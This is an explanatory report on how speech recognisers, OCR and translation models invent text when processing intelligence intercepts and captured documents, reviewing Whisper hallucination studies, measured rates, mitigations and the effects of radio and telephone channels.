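# Invented Content in Machine Transcription and Translation of Intercepts and Captured Documents

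## How intercepts and captured documents become readable text

Military and intelligence services collect far more foreign speech and writing than their own people can listen to or read. Some of it comes from intercepts, which are communications, here mostly by radio or telephone, that a service collects without the consent of the people talking. The rest comes from document exploitation, which means extracting intelligence from captured papers, phones and computers. The analysts who need the material often do not know the language, so someone has to turn it into text they can read. That used to be the job of linguists, people qualified in the source language who transcribe, translate or check the material, but software now does a growing share of it.

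Besides making ordinary mistakes, the software sometimes produces text with no basis in the audio, the image or the source text, called "invented text" here. The technical literature calls this hallucination, but that term is broader. *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026) applies it to fluent, plausible responses that are factually incorrect, fabricated or irrelevant, which would include a chatbot's wrong answer about a capital city.

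### One call

A four-minute telephone call between two men, with static on the line and long pauses, would pass through a series of programs, each working on the output of the one before. Engineers call this a cascade. Few of its component programs are new. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)*, a 2006 item in the internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency, already discussed speaker, language and dialect recognition, machine translation and speech-to-text search.

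The first step is voice activity detection, software that cuts the recording into very short stretches, scores each one for the presence of speech and discards those without speech. A service that lacks it has trouble measuring its backlog. The Washington Times (2004) reported that when the Justice Department's inspector general audited FBI translation that year, the bureau's systems could not filter out unintelligible audio and "white noise", so nobody could say how much of the unreviewed material needed a translator. Linguists do this sorting by ear. SIDtoday's *Trade Jargon* (2003), a glossary of NSA transcribers' slang, defines "scan" as listening quickly through a recording to decide whether it merits transcription. It also gives a five-point scale for clarity, from 1 (nothing intelligible) to 5 (nearly perfect sound).

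The next step is language identification. A program compares the speech with the languages in its training data and gives each a score. The references in *The 2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (2023) show that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run evaluations of such programs since 1996. The language identified determines which recogniser gets the audio. If the two men speak a dialect that the program identifies as a neighbouring language, the wrong recogniser will usually still produce text, whereas a linguist who does not understand the dialect can say so and hand the recording to a colleague.

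Diarization then splits the recording by speaker and labels each stretch "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2". NSA transcribers wrote "ui male" or "ui fem" for an unidentified man or woman, and a transcriber who knew a voice well enough could name the speaker.

Next, speech recognition turns each stretch into written words in the speakers' own language. The human counterpart is transcription, which SIDtoday distinguishes from translation because the transcriber writes down what she hears in the original language. The DoD Cyber Exchange, which publishes the US Defense Department's descriptions of such jobs, lists transcription among a language analyst's tasks.

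The transcribers marked how sure they were of what they heard. A% beside a word meant that the transcriber was positive, B% that she thought it was right, and C% that it sounded like that word but she could not be sure. When she could not suggest a word, she wrote 1-2G for one or two garbled words, XG for an unknown number of garbled words, and 1-2M for one or two missing words. An experienced colleague usually checked a beginner's work.

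Transcribers relied on context as well as sound. An article in Cryptolog, an NSA journal, argued in the 1970s that nobody can transcribe speech correctly without understanding what it means. Transcribers also kept a reverse dictionary, which sorts words from their last letter backwards, for when only the end of a word came through. Given "...partment", they looked up the candidates and chose one that fit the sentence. So people fill gaps from context too, and the marks let transcribers tell the reader that they had done so.

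In a cascade, translation software works from the transcript and has no access to the audio. ZNetwork's *The Computers Are Listening*, a repost of a 2015 investigation by the news site The Intercept, quotes a description of a US government tool for foreign news that transcribed speech in the original language and then machine-translated the transcript into English. Current research still uses this arrangement. In *VoxSumm* (2026), a collection of long spoken news reports for testing translation and summarisation, the prompt for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro includes a warning that the transcript may contain errors but requests only the translation, which leaves no place for a doubt marker such as B%. Another set-up in the same work gives the audio directly to a single model, Gemma 4-12B, and requests two lines, a translation and a one-sentence summary. This set-up produces no foreign-language transcript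 for a linguist to compare with the recording.

The call ends up in a search index, a summary, or both. In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme called Babel. Its goal, as The Intercept (2015) quotes it, was speech recognition for any human language, so that analysts could search massive amounts of recorded speech. Democracy Now! reported that NSA analysts called their own earlier version "Google for Voice". A gist is the human equivalent of the summary, a short account in the reader's language of what the speakers said.

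The risk from a false word depends on whether anyone plays the recording. The survey *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) suggests treating speech search in some applications as triage, a way to select recordings for an expert speaker to review, because people skim audio slowly and speech translation is less accurate than text translation. A false word then takes up a few minutes of a linguist's time. If the summary goes into a report and nobody plays the recording, the false word is reported as intelligence.

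### One page

A captured document goes through fewer steps than an intercept. The contents list of a document-exploitation procedure released by the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) covers, in order, reception, initial analysis, prioritisation and triage, entry into a shared system, and translation teams. At some point, someone scans or photographs the page. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image into text in the original language, and software translates that text. If a linguist is available, they read the page itself, decide whether it is worth translating in full, and write "illegible" where the ink has run.

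Older OCR tends to make obvious errors. One scan of the Cryptolog article has "mea¢ng" where the page has "meaning", and another copy has "stTUcture" for "structure". A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text and can transcribe a page on request, generates its output word by word, so it can turn a smudge into a correctly spelled word.

### Why services automate

Because a person had to listen, the NSA could cover only a tiny percentage of telephone traffic, according to the Benton Institute's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text*. In a 2006 memo quoted by Green (2015) in *NSA conducts real-time analysis of spoken communications*, NSA promoters of language technology promised that it would let one analyst sort through "millions" of recordings a day. Their claim was promotional, but it shows the scale they had in mind. In 2004, the FBI had hundreds of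 thousands of hours of untranslated audio and had failed to review more than a third of its al-Qaida intercepts within the 12 hours its director required, according to CBS News' *Terror Surveillance Backlog At FBI*. Auditors blamed a shortage of linguists and poor computer systems.

More recent figures measure the shortage only indirectly. Michal Rahimi gives two in *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, a June 2026 article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. As of 2016, fewer than 500 people across the three British armed services had professional working proficiency (Level 3) or better. As of 2023, only three of the eight active-duty US Army special operations formations met a guideline that 80 percent of personnel reach a minimum level in a foreign language.

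The British number comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces* (2016), a parliamentary answer that counted 464 people, but only in the eleven languages the questioner had named. Fifteen were in Russian and none in Ukrainian, and the list did not include Mandarin or Korean. George Allison reported in the UK Defence Journal that the ministry had 163 Russian and 99 Arabic specialists by January 2024, but that count covers Level 2 and above, so comparing the two counts can't show a trend. The American number comes from *Special Operations Forces*, a 2023 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, which found that no more than three formations met the goal in any year from fiscal 2018 to 2022. The minimum is elementary proficiency, and the soldiers mostly need it to work with foreign partners, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people can transcribe a bad telephone line.

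Rahimi argues against replacing linguists with language models because the models reproduce the biases of their training text. Defaulting to a male "combatant", for example, could open a wrong line of inquiry. Rahimi also argues that models will inevitably hallucinate on unfamiliar input, whatever the mitigation, and that many languages have too little data, including Swahili with its 200 million speakers. The article adds that Uzbek has no military terminology at all, which seems unlikely because Uzbekistan has an army. Speech makes these problems worse, and the article cites recognition rates for Mandarin tones that drop from about 95 percent on isolated tones to 80 percent in continuous speech. The article also appeals to culture and gesture, describing how a suspect's hand movement convinced an Israeli interrogator. That argument applies to interpreters in the room, since gestures aren't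 visible in an intercept.

According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute article, machine translation can need as many as three corrections per sentence, and making them takes too long for a military campaign. That may be true, but a linguist working from scratch is unlikely to be faster, and a service short of time may skip the corrections. The article also cites the head of the Israeli army's language school, who said in 2025 that the war in Gaza had shown how wrong it was to believe technology could replace people in language work.

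Others argue for fewer linguists, or different ones. Divergent Options' *An Assessment of Human-Technological Teaming Solutions for Intelligence Collection Purposes* (2026) proposes a small cadre trained in the target languages to work alongside machine translation. Sergeant Major Michael Dean writes that US special operations forces have long worked effectively with or without specific language skills. While this is debated, the Pentagon has contracted the firm LILT to supply AI translation across the services, according to PR Newswire's *CDAO Foreign Language AI Initiative Delivers Real-World Impact*. Public measurements from intelligence work would help settle the argument, but the most obvious source, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Intelligence Agencies' Use of Human Language Technology* (2023), is classified.

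### Picking the next word

Many current recognisers, translators and page readers share one mechanism. The model takes the input (audio, a sentence, an image) together with the words it has already written, and computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary as the next one. It picks one, usually the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, until the item it picks is a marker that means "stop". (The items are often pieces of words, which changes nothing here.) In symbols, with *x* for the input, the probability of a whole output is

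P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probability of each word depends on the input and the words so far. Suppose one of the two men says "the two trucks will reach the north bridge before dawn", and the model has transcribed everything up to "north". On a clear line, it might give "bridge" a probability of 0.97 (the numbers here are made up). If static covers that word, the audio contributes almost nothing and the model has to rely on the earlier words, so it might give "bridge" 0.30, "road" 0.25 and "gate" 0.20. The model picks "bridge" in both cases, so the transcripts look the same. The transcript would still read "bridge" if the man had said "depot" under the static. The model then treats "bridge" as settled when it predicts the next word, so a wrong guess can affect the words that follow.

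### Counting errors

The standard score for a recogniser is word error rate. Someone first prepares a reference text, a correct human transcript, and then counts the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The sentence about the trucks has ten words, so each mistake adds 10 percentage points to the word error rate. Dropping "will" does no harm, but it counts as much as changing "north" to "south" or inserting "not" before "reach", either of which sends the ambush to the wrong bridge. Character error rate applies the same formula to characters, which suits OCR and languages that do not put spaces between words. Changing "north" to "south" alters two of the sentence's 54 characters, counting spaces, for a rate of 3.7 percent.

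The effect of inserted words on the word error rate depends on the length of the reference transcript. If the software adds "bring the other weapons too" after "dawn" in a ten-word sentence, the five insertions produce an error rate of 50 percent, but in a 10,000-word transcript they add only 0.05 of a percentage point. The rate can't be calculated for a stretch of pure static, because there are no reference words and the formula would divide by zero.

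For a reader of the finished English, it helps to sort errors by what happened to the meaning:

- **Omission**: the man said it and the text lacks it.
- **Substitution**: the recogniser or the OCR program wrote a different word from the one in the source.
- **Mistranslation**: the foreign word is right and the English is wrong, as when a battalion's operation becomes a surgeon's.
- **Invention**: the text contains something that corresponds to nothing in the source.

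The first three kinds of error often leave a trace. An omission can break a sentence, or leave three words of text for twenty seconds of speech. A substituted word frequently makes no sense in context, such as "surgeon" in the middle of a battalion's orders. These signs are not reliable, and even a missing sentence can go unnoticed. Invented text is harder to detect because the model chooses words that follow plausibly from the ones before, and a reader who doesn't know the language can judge the text only by whether it seems plausible. The invented sentence is grammatical and on topic, and it fills the stretch of recording where a gap would have shown. To find it, someone who knows the language well enough has to check the text against the original audio or page.

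## Why speech recognisers write words nobody said

Much of the research on invented text in speech recognition concerns Whisper, a program OpenAI released in 2022. Its code and trained model are free to download, so a service could run it on its own machines without sending audio to anyone. Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser, but Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for its large-v3 version, roughly eight times as many as for the nearest open rival.

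### Inside Whisper

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads anything shorter to that length. The four-minute call between the two men would fill eight windows. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens to each one. Every 10 milliseconds, the program measures how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands. A neural network called the encoder turns those measurements into vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 20 milliseconds, or 1,500 per window. The encoder outputs no words, and it produces 1,500 vectors whether the window is full of speech or contains only hiss.

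Another network, the decoder, writes the text. It uses the next-word method that many recognisers and translators share, choosing each token from

P(next token | earlier tokens, audio)

where a token is a word or a piece of one and "audio" stands for the encoder's vectors. The notation in *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) splits the earlier tokens into the text written so far and a short prompt that sets the task. The prompt names one of 99 languages and selects either transcription or translation into English. With translation, Whisper goes straight from foreign speech to English and leaves no transcript in between. OpenAI also trained the decoder to predict a special no-speech marker when a window contains no speech.

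The decoder can also receive the text of the previous window, which helps it with ambiguous sounds. An invented sentence in the third window of the call can therefore affect the fourth.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Radford and colleagues filtered these transcripts automatically, then inspected the worst sources and found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. Early versions of the model also tended to write plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers. Many training transcripts named the speaker, so the decoder had learned to produce a name even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals it. OpenAI removed this tendency by training the model a little further on transcripts without names.

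### When the audio carries little evidence

The speaker names show the decoder supplying something that the audio did not contain. The same thing happens with ordinary words under static, as when the man on the telephone says "depot" and the transcript reads "bridge". Bayes' rule shows how bad the line has to be:

odds of "bridge" against "depot" = expectation × fit

Expectation is how much more likely "bridge" is than "depot" given only the earlier words, and fit is how much better the sound matches "bridge". Say the expectation is 15 to 1 (the numbers are again made up). On a clear line the sound might match "depot" a thousand times better, so the fit is 1/1000, the odds for "bridge" fall to 0.015 to 1, and the decoder writes "depot". Under static the sound might match "depot" only twice as well. The odds are then 7.5 to 1 for "bridge", so the decoder wrongly writes "bridge". As the sound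 fades further, the fit approaches 1 and the odds approach the expectation alone. Whisper does not calculate the two factors separately, but training pushes its probabilities towards their product.

A window with no speech is the extreme case, because the decoder may have no earlier words to use either. It then produces the text that usually accompanied such audio in training. For example, online videos often end with music or room noise, and the subtitles there may thank the viewers or credit the subtitler.

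Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, measured how often Whisper writes words when there is no speech. They collected 301,317 files of animal, machine and nature sounds, artificial noise and silence, and removed everything tagged as speech, singing or music. Whisper's large-v3 model wrote words or numbers for 40.3 percent of the files. "Thank you" accounted for a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" for another tenth, and a credit to the Amara subtitling community appeared more than 500 times. Whisper produced 41,231 different texts, and all but 1,270 of them occurred only once. These one-off texts made up a third of all outputs.

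Whether Whisper invented text depended more on the length of a clip than on the kind of sound. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths. Whisper invented text for 52.1 percent of them at one second, 11.6 percent at ten seconds and 62.3 percent at thirty. The same recording usually produced different text at a different length, so nobody could predict the words from the sound.

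Repetition loops occur because the decoder predicts each token partly from its own earlier output. In ordinary text, a phrase that has just repeated is fairly likely to repeat again, so once the decoder has written a phrase twice, each further copy makes the next more probable. Unless the audio clearly supports another word, the decoder may not stop for a long time. Radford and colleagues found that loops were more common when the decoder always chose the most probable token. Decoder size may matter too. Zolkepli tested 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase repeats a known number of times. At the 95th percentile, large-v3 wrote the right number of repeats, while turbo, a version with four decoder layers instead of 32, wrote 18.3 times too many. A loop looks wrong even to a reader who doesn't know the source language.

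### Invention in ordinary conversation

A test on speech is closer to the real task than a test on noise such as a jackhammer. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of English audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for segments where the two runs differed and Whisper had written more words than the human transcript contained. They then checked those segments by hand.

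They found invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. The true rate was probably higher, since the method misses any invention that came out identically both times.

Whisper usually transcribed the real sentence well and then added words nobody said. After one speaker mentioned "three guys who take care of me", it added two names, Mike and Coleman, with a role for each. It also described the leader of some "related units" as the speaker's uncle and put the speaker in command of inmates. In an intercept, these additions would look like evidence of two named people, a family tie and a chain of command.

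Koenecke and colleagues classed 38 percent of the transcripts containing invented text as harmful. Violent or sexual content and stereotypes appeared in 19 percent, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13 percent, and false authority, such as website addresses and thanks to viewers, in 8 percent. An intelligence service would rank these harms differently, because an analyst can ignore a line thanking viewers, but an invented relationship could put someone in a network diagram.

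Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019). Koenecke and colleagues suggest that pauses are responsible. Non-vocal stretches made up 41 percent of the audio from speakers with aphasia and 15 percent of the controls'. That fits the explanation, but the difference within each group was small. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with invented text were 42.4 percent non-vocal on average, and the others were 40.6 percent. A service that checked only the recordings with the longest pauses would miss most of the inventions.

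These rates also describe the Whisper service of early 2023. In December of that year, after OpenAI updated the software, Whisper still invented content in only 12 of the 187 segments. In a random sample of 250 segments, one had an invention that had not appeared in the spring.

Koenecke's team had trimmed its audio to single sentences, but a raw intercept can have long gaps between sentences. Barański and colleagues tested something closer to that by adding other sounds before or after 80 short speech clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. The share of outputs containing a loop or a known invented phrase was 11.9 percent with ten seconds of added sound and 44.5 percent with thirty. Plain silence had nearly as strong an effect as noise. The share rose most sharply once a file ran past 30 seconds and needed another window.

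### Recognisers with other designs

Some recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) instead of a decoder like Whisper's. A CTC model labels each short slice of audio with a letter, a piece of a word or a "blank", which means nothing new. The program then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks, so that n, n, blank, o, r, r, t, h becomes "north". Because the label for one slice does not depend on the labels chosen for the others, the model cannot continue a sentence from its own output, and it can return blanks for hiss. Its mistakes tend to be misspelt fragments, which a reader can spot. Engineers often add a separate language model to correct the spelling, which brings back some of the risk of invented words.

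A transducer has a small network that reads the earlier tokens, so it learns something about which tokens tend to follow others. It moves through the audio slice by slice, and at each step it can either write a token or go on to the next slice without writing anything.

Newer recognisers rely more on patterns learned from text. They feed the encoder's output into a large language model trained on far more writing than any collection of transcripts contains. This should help with an unclear word in the middle of a sentence, but it should also make the text invented from static more convincing than Whisper's "thank you".

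These are predictions from the designs, and the comparison in *Careless Whisper* does little to test them. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they sent the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked those segments because Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser may fail on different ones. Even two versions of Whisper differ in where they fail. When Zolkepli collected recordings on which large-v3 looped, turbo looped on only 17.2 percent of them.

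A fairer test would run several recognisers on the same audio and have people mark the invented content in each output. The HALAS dataset does this for seven recognisers on company earnings calls, but *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) uses only the Whisper part.

The problem may also pass from one model to another through training data. Developers often run Whisper over untranscribed audio and train a new model on the result. Zolkepli gives Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper as examples, along with Granary, an Nvidia dataset in 25 languages used to train the recognisers Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3. The makers of such datasets filter out transcripts that look wrong or invented. Zolkepli argues that this removes the clips that could train a new model to write nothing when nobody speaks, so the new model inherits the fault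 even though its training data contains no examples of it.

The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test any of these models. The benchmark covers only five versions of Whisper, three from OpenAI and two that the company Mesolitica adapted for Malay. Canary's developers also added non-speech audio to their training data to reduce invented text, so Canary may avoid at least part of the problem.

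### Why the published rates differ so much

Published rates of invented text for large-v3 alone range from well under 1 percent to 100 percent, partly because the audio differs. Zolkepli ran large-v3 over several collections and kept a clip if the output repeated a token six or more times in a row, or contained words where a voice detector found no speech. The share of clips kept was 54.7 percent for AudioSet (unsorted YouTube clips), 2.94 percent for meetings recorded with distant microphones, 0.05 percent for parliamentary speeches and 0.01 percent for a carefully prepared speech collection. It was 0.41 percent for GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube, along with podcasts, but whose makers cut the recordings down to the speech.

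The measured rate of invented content can depend as much on the counting rule as on the audio. On earnings calls from the Earnings-22 collection, Zolkepli's automatic rule flagged 0.39 percent of clips, while the human annotators whose labels Jasiński and colleagues use marked 858 of 3,611 outputs, or 23.8 percent. The annotators counted single inserted words such as "was", which Zolkepli's rule does not count when someone is talking.

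Reported rates also depend on which transcripts are filtered out before counting. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 invents text for 76.1 percent of the 8,732 street sounds in UrbanSound8K, a standard collection. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 96.0 percent. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discard a transcript whenever Whisper gives the no-speech marker a probability above 0.6. Aparin and colleagues also require that Whisper give its own text a low probability, so they discard fewer transcripts.

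| Source | Audio | What counted as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interview sentences (2023 service) | Phrases or sentences, confirmed by hand | 1.4% |
| Zolkepli | Earnings calls | Long repetitions, or words where a detector found no speech | 0.39% |
| Jasiński and colleagues | Earnings calls | Anything annotators marked, down to one word | 23.8% |
| Barański and colleagues | Sounds without speech or music | Any letters or numbers | 40.3% |
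| Zolkepli | Room tone | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Street sounds | Text left after one filter | 76.1% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Street sounds | Clips that pass a looser filter | 96.0% |

Published rates vary more than tenfold. The audio and the counting rule explain far more of that spread than Zolkepli's explanation, which is that some researchers count words and others count any output at all. In Zolkepli's own test on room tone, that choice only changes the result from 61.9 to 100 percent. None of the figures come from intercepts, and Zolkepli's benchmark has no telephone-quality audio. A service that feeds whole recordings to Whisper, gaps included, will probably get rates closer to those for AudioSet than to those for the parliamentary speeches.

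### Keeping silence away from the recogniser

The obvious remedy for Whisper's errors on audio without speech is to run voice activity detection first. Barański and colleagues tested two detectors on speech clips with added noise. Without a detector, 21.3 percent of the outputs contained a loop or a known invented phrase, and the word error rate was 104.8 percent (inserted words can push this rate past 100). With a neural detector called Silero, those figures fell to 0.2 and 8.0 percent. The WebRTC detector reduced them only to 12.5 and 68.3 percent, so readers can't conclude much from the claim that a system "uses voice activity detection" alone.

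Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, which runs a speech detector before Whisper. With the detector, Whisper invented text for 5.2 percent of non-speech clips on average across three collections. WhisperX also kept every clip from LibriSpeech, a standard English test set of audiobook readings, and made fewer errors on them than Whisper alone. But audiobooks are about the easiest speech to recognise. If the detector classifies a faint voice under static as noise, it removes the voice before the audio reaches the recogniser.

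### Whisper's own thresholds

OpenAI built some protection against invented text into the program that runs Whisper. After each window, the program averages the log probabilities of the tokens it wrote. If the average is below −1 (a typical token probability of about 0.37), it tries again with more randomness in choosing tokens. It also tries again if the text shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4 when compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. It treats the window as silent if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average is below −1.

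The average is a weak test because it measures the probability the decoder assigned to its own words, and stock phrases are very probable. Aparin and colleagues note that invented text often scores well on this average while the no-speech probability stays low, so it passes both tests. Jasiński and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier trained on Whisper's three internal scores could separate inventions from other output. Its F1 score, which combines the share of inventions it found with the share of its alarms that were right, was 23.6 percent, whereas flagging every transcript would score about 38 percent at the dataset's overall rate of invention.

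Even this protection may be missing. Companies that transcribe audio in bulk often run Whisper on general software for serving AI models. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a common choice, has no settings for the no-speech, compression or probability thresholds, so the next program in the cascade receives whatever the decoder wrote.

### Lists of known phrases

Some inventions recur so often that a program can search for them and delete them. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of such phrases, and after a program had deleted them and removed loops, the share of outputs with inventions fell from 21.3 percent to zero. That result was guaranteed, because they had counted only loops and listed phrases as inventions in this test. The word error rate is a better guide, and it was still 17.1 percent, about twice the rate with the Silero detector alone. Combining the detector with the deletions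 brought it down to 6.5 percent.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list of invented phrases from one collection of sounds and tested it on others. On street sounds, it lowered the rate of invention only from 76.1 to 75.4 percent. Zolkepli's much larger list has 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On clips without speech, 53.6 percent of what large-v3 wrote matched a listed phrase exactly, so exact matching would miss nearly half.

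Lists of phrases to delete also work poorly for phrases that people really say. Barański and colleagues left "thank you" off their list because it is so common in English, even though it was Whisper's most frequent invention. In an intercept, the phrases that a list can safely delete, such as subtitle credits, are also the least likely to mislead anyone. They might even be useful as a sign that the recogniser was working on a stretch without speech, and deleting them would remove that clue.

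### Changing the model

The remaining methods change the model's internal values or its training. Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the internal values of Whisper's encoder as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified the ten features that best predicted whether Whisper would mistake a sound for speech, and shifted them while the model was running to make that mistake less likely. Across 26,963 test clips, the rate at which Whisper large-v3 invented text fell from 86.88 to 27.33 percent.

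The remedy made English transcription moderately worse, raising the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech from 2.11 to 3.70 percent. On Chinese speech from FLEURS, a multilingual test set, it raised the character error rate from 9.29 to 59.92 percent, and a milder setting still left the rate at 42.87 percent. Aparin and colleagues think this is partly because nobody had trained the autoencoder on Chinese. A service listening to foreign speech could not use a remedy that adds so many errors, at least until someone builds an autoencoder for the languages it needs.

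Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder instead. They compared its internal values for sounds that did and did not trigger invented text, and found the few directions in which the values differed most. They then removed the values' components along those directions whenever Whisper gave the no-speech marker a probability of at least 0.05. On the street sounds, large-v3's rate of invented text fell from 76.1 to 2.7 percent. (For another collection, FSD50K, they report the same rate before the change, 21.35 percent, for both the small and the large model, which may be a slip.) However, the system also discarded 2.86 percent of clean LibriSpeech clips as silence, up from 0.04 percent. When they applied the change to every clip regardless of the no-speech probability, that figure rose to 10.5 percent.

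They suggest keeping the rejected clips and flagging them for a person to review, which helps only if the service has someone available to do it. Their method also relies on raising the no-speech probability so that the threshold can reject the clip, so serving software without that threshold would not reject it.

Retraining can make a model less likely to write words when nobody is speaking, without any threshold. One of the Malay versions in Zolkepli's benchmark started from turbo and was trained on a mix that included audio without speech. It wrote words over 9.3 percent of the non-speech sounds, against 80.7 percent for turbo. But it also missed much more speech. When Zolkepli played each model short phrases in a synthetic voice, this one recovered 41.1 percent of them, against 68.0 percent for turbo. It returned nothing for 58 percent of the clips in which a word or phrase was repeated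 several times. People repeat themselves on bad lines, so this model may omit important speech, such as a warning shouted three times.

Training on silence alone had made the model write less, whether or not anyone was speaking. Zolkepli deliberately produced the same result by retraining large-v3 on a mix in which 77 percent of the clips had an empty transcript. Of the models trained on that mix, the one that wrote least produced words for only 7.1 percent of a set of recordings without speech, but it recovered 29.2 percent of the spoken phrases.

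Zolkepli's remedy is to train on clips of noise, for which the correct transcript is empty, and on clips in which a voice does say "thank you for watching". Adding 22,845 clips with spoken phrases reduced invented words in 31 of 33 paired experiments and improved the recovery of phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of 42 clips of room tone, compared with 26 for large-v3, and recovered 82.7 percent of the phrases, up from 69.8 percent.

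The retrained Whisper model still wrote words 47.8 percent of the time on the recordings without speech, down from 99.9 percent, although Zolkepli had collected these clips because Whisper failed on them. The model also became less accurate in other languages, with its average character error rate across 58 languages in FLEURS rising from 30.5 to 39.8 percent. Every model that Zolkepli retrained did worse across these languages than the original, though most scored about the same as before in English.

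## Speech recognition on tactical radio and telephone audio

Researchers have studied invented text mostly in transcripts of interviews, meetings and online video, where a microphone captures the full range of the voice. An intercept has passed through a telephone or radio link, which removes or distorts part of the speech before transcription software receives it.

### What the channel does to speech

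A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Much of the sound that separates "s" from "f" lies above that range, which is why people spell their names over the phone. The recogniser still receives a clear voice, but the sound may match two words almost equally well, so the likely error is a wrong word that fits the sentence.

Many digital radios use a low-bit-rate voice coder, which sends a short description of the speech, such as its pitch and the rough shape of its spectrum, instead of the sound wave. The receiving radio builds a synthetic voice from that description. If bits get lost on the way, the radio may produce a wrong sound that still resembles speech, so a voice detector will probably let it through.

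Push-to-talk radios can affect the audio at the start and end of a transmission. A soldier who starts talking before the transmitter is ready loses the first syllable, which could reverse the meaning of an order if that syllable is "don't". When he releases the button, the receiver often emits a short burst of noise before its squelch circuit mutes it. Barański and colleagues found that Whisper often writes words for sounds that contain no speech, so it may do the same for a squelch burst.

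| Condition | Effect on the speech | Most likely error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone band | Removes high frequencies | Substitution | Inferred |
| Low-bit-rate coder with lost bits | Distorts a synthetic voice | Substitution | Total errors measured, type inferred |
| Push-to-talk clipping | Cuts off the first syllable | Deletion | Inferred |
| Squelch burst | Adds noise without speech | Invention | Inferred from other sounds without speech |
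| Fading | Weakens or removes parts of a sentence | Deletion, or invention in a long gap | Total errors measured, type inferred |
| Jamming | Covers speech with noise or tones | Deletion or invention, depending on the recogniser | Inferred |
| Crosstalk | Adds another conversation | Real words from the wrong people | Inferred |
| Stressed speaker | Changes pitch, loudness and speed | Substitution | Inferred |
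| Whispering | Removes the vibration of the vocal cords | Deletion by the voice detector, or substitution | Inferred |

Meeting recordings give some direct evidence that a worse channel leads to more added words. The AMI collection includes recordings of the same meetings from headset microphones and from a single distant microphone. The improvements reported in *Grounded in Sound* (2026) imply that its recogniser, before any remedy, inserted words at a rate of about 2 percent on the headset audio and nearly 6 percent on the distant audio.

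Rowe and Valin (2025), in *RADE*, simulated long-range radio, which reflects off the upper atmosphere and fades. They passed 500 clips of read English through several radio systems and transcribed the output with Whisper. As the signal weakened, the word error rate rose gradually with analogue radio but abruptly with one digital system, at the point where error correction broke down. Analogue radio therefore lets only part of the speech through across a wide range of conditions, and a decoder is most likely to complete a sentence by guessing in those conditions.

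One radio system uses a neural network at the receiving end to generate the voice. In its developers' tests, it needed less signal than analogue radio for the same error rate. But a network trained to produce speech might turn noise into a clear but wrong word, and an overall error rate can't show whether that happened.

*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025) compared speech recognition software with human listeners. A synthetic voice read 60 random New Jersey licence plates in the NATO alphabet. The researchers encoded the recordings with either P.25 Phase 2, used in public-safety radio, or the AMR wideband coder, then introduced bit errors in bursts of different sizes. Twenty-nine online workers, who could play each clip only once, beat Google's recogniser in every condition. Whisper matched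 them only at the smallest burst size, where the bit-error probability appears to have been zero, and the gap between people and software widened as the bursts grew.

A program that processes the transcript can also hide a recogniser's error. In this set-up, a parser replaced each transcribed word with the NATO alphabet word it most resembled, so a garbled word came out as a valid letter, with no sign that it was a guess.

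### RATS and the search for speech

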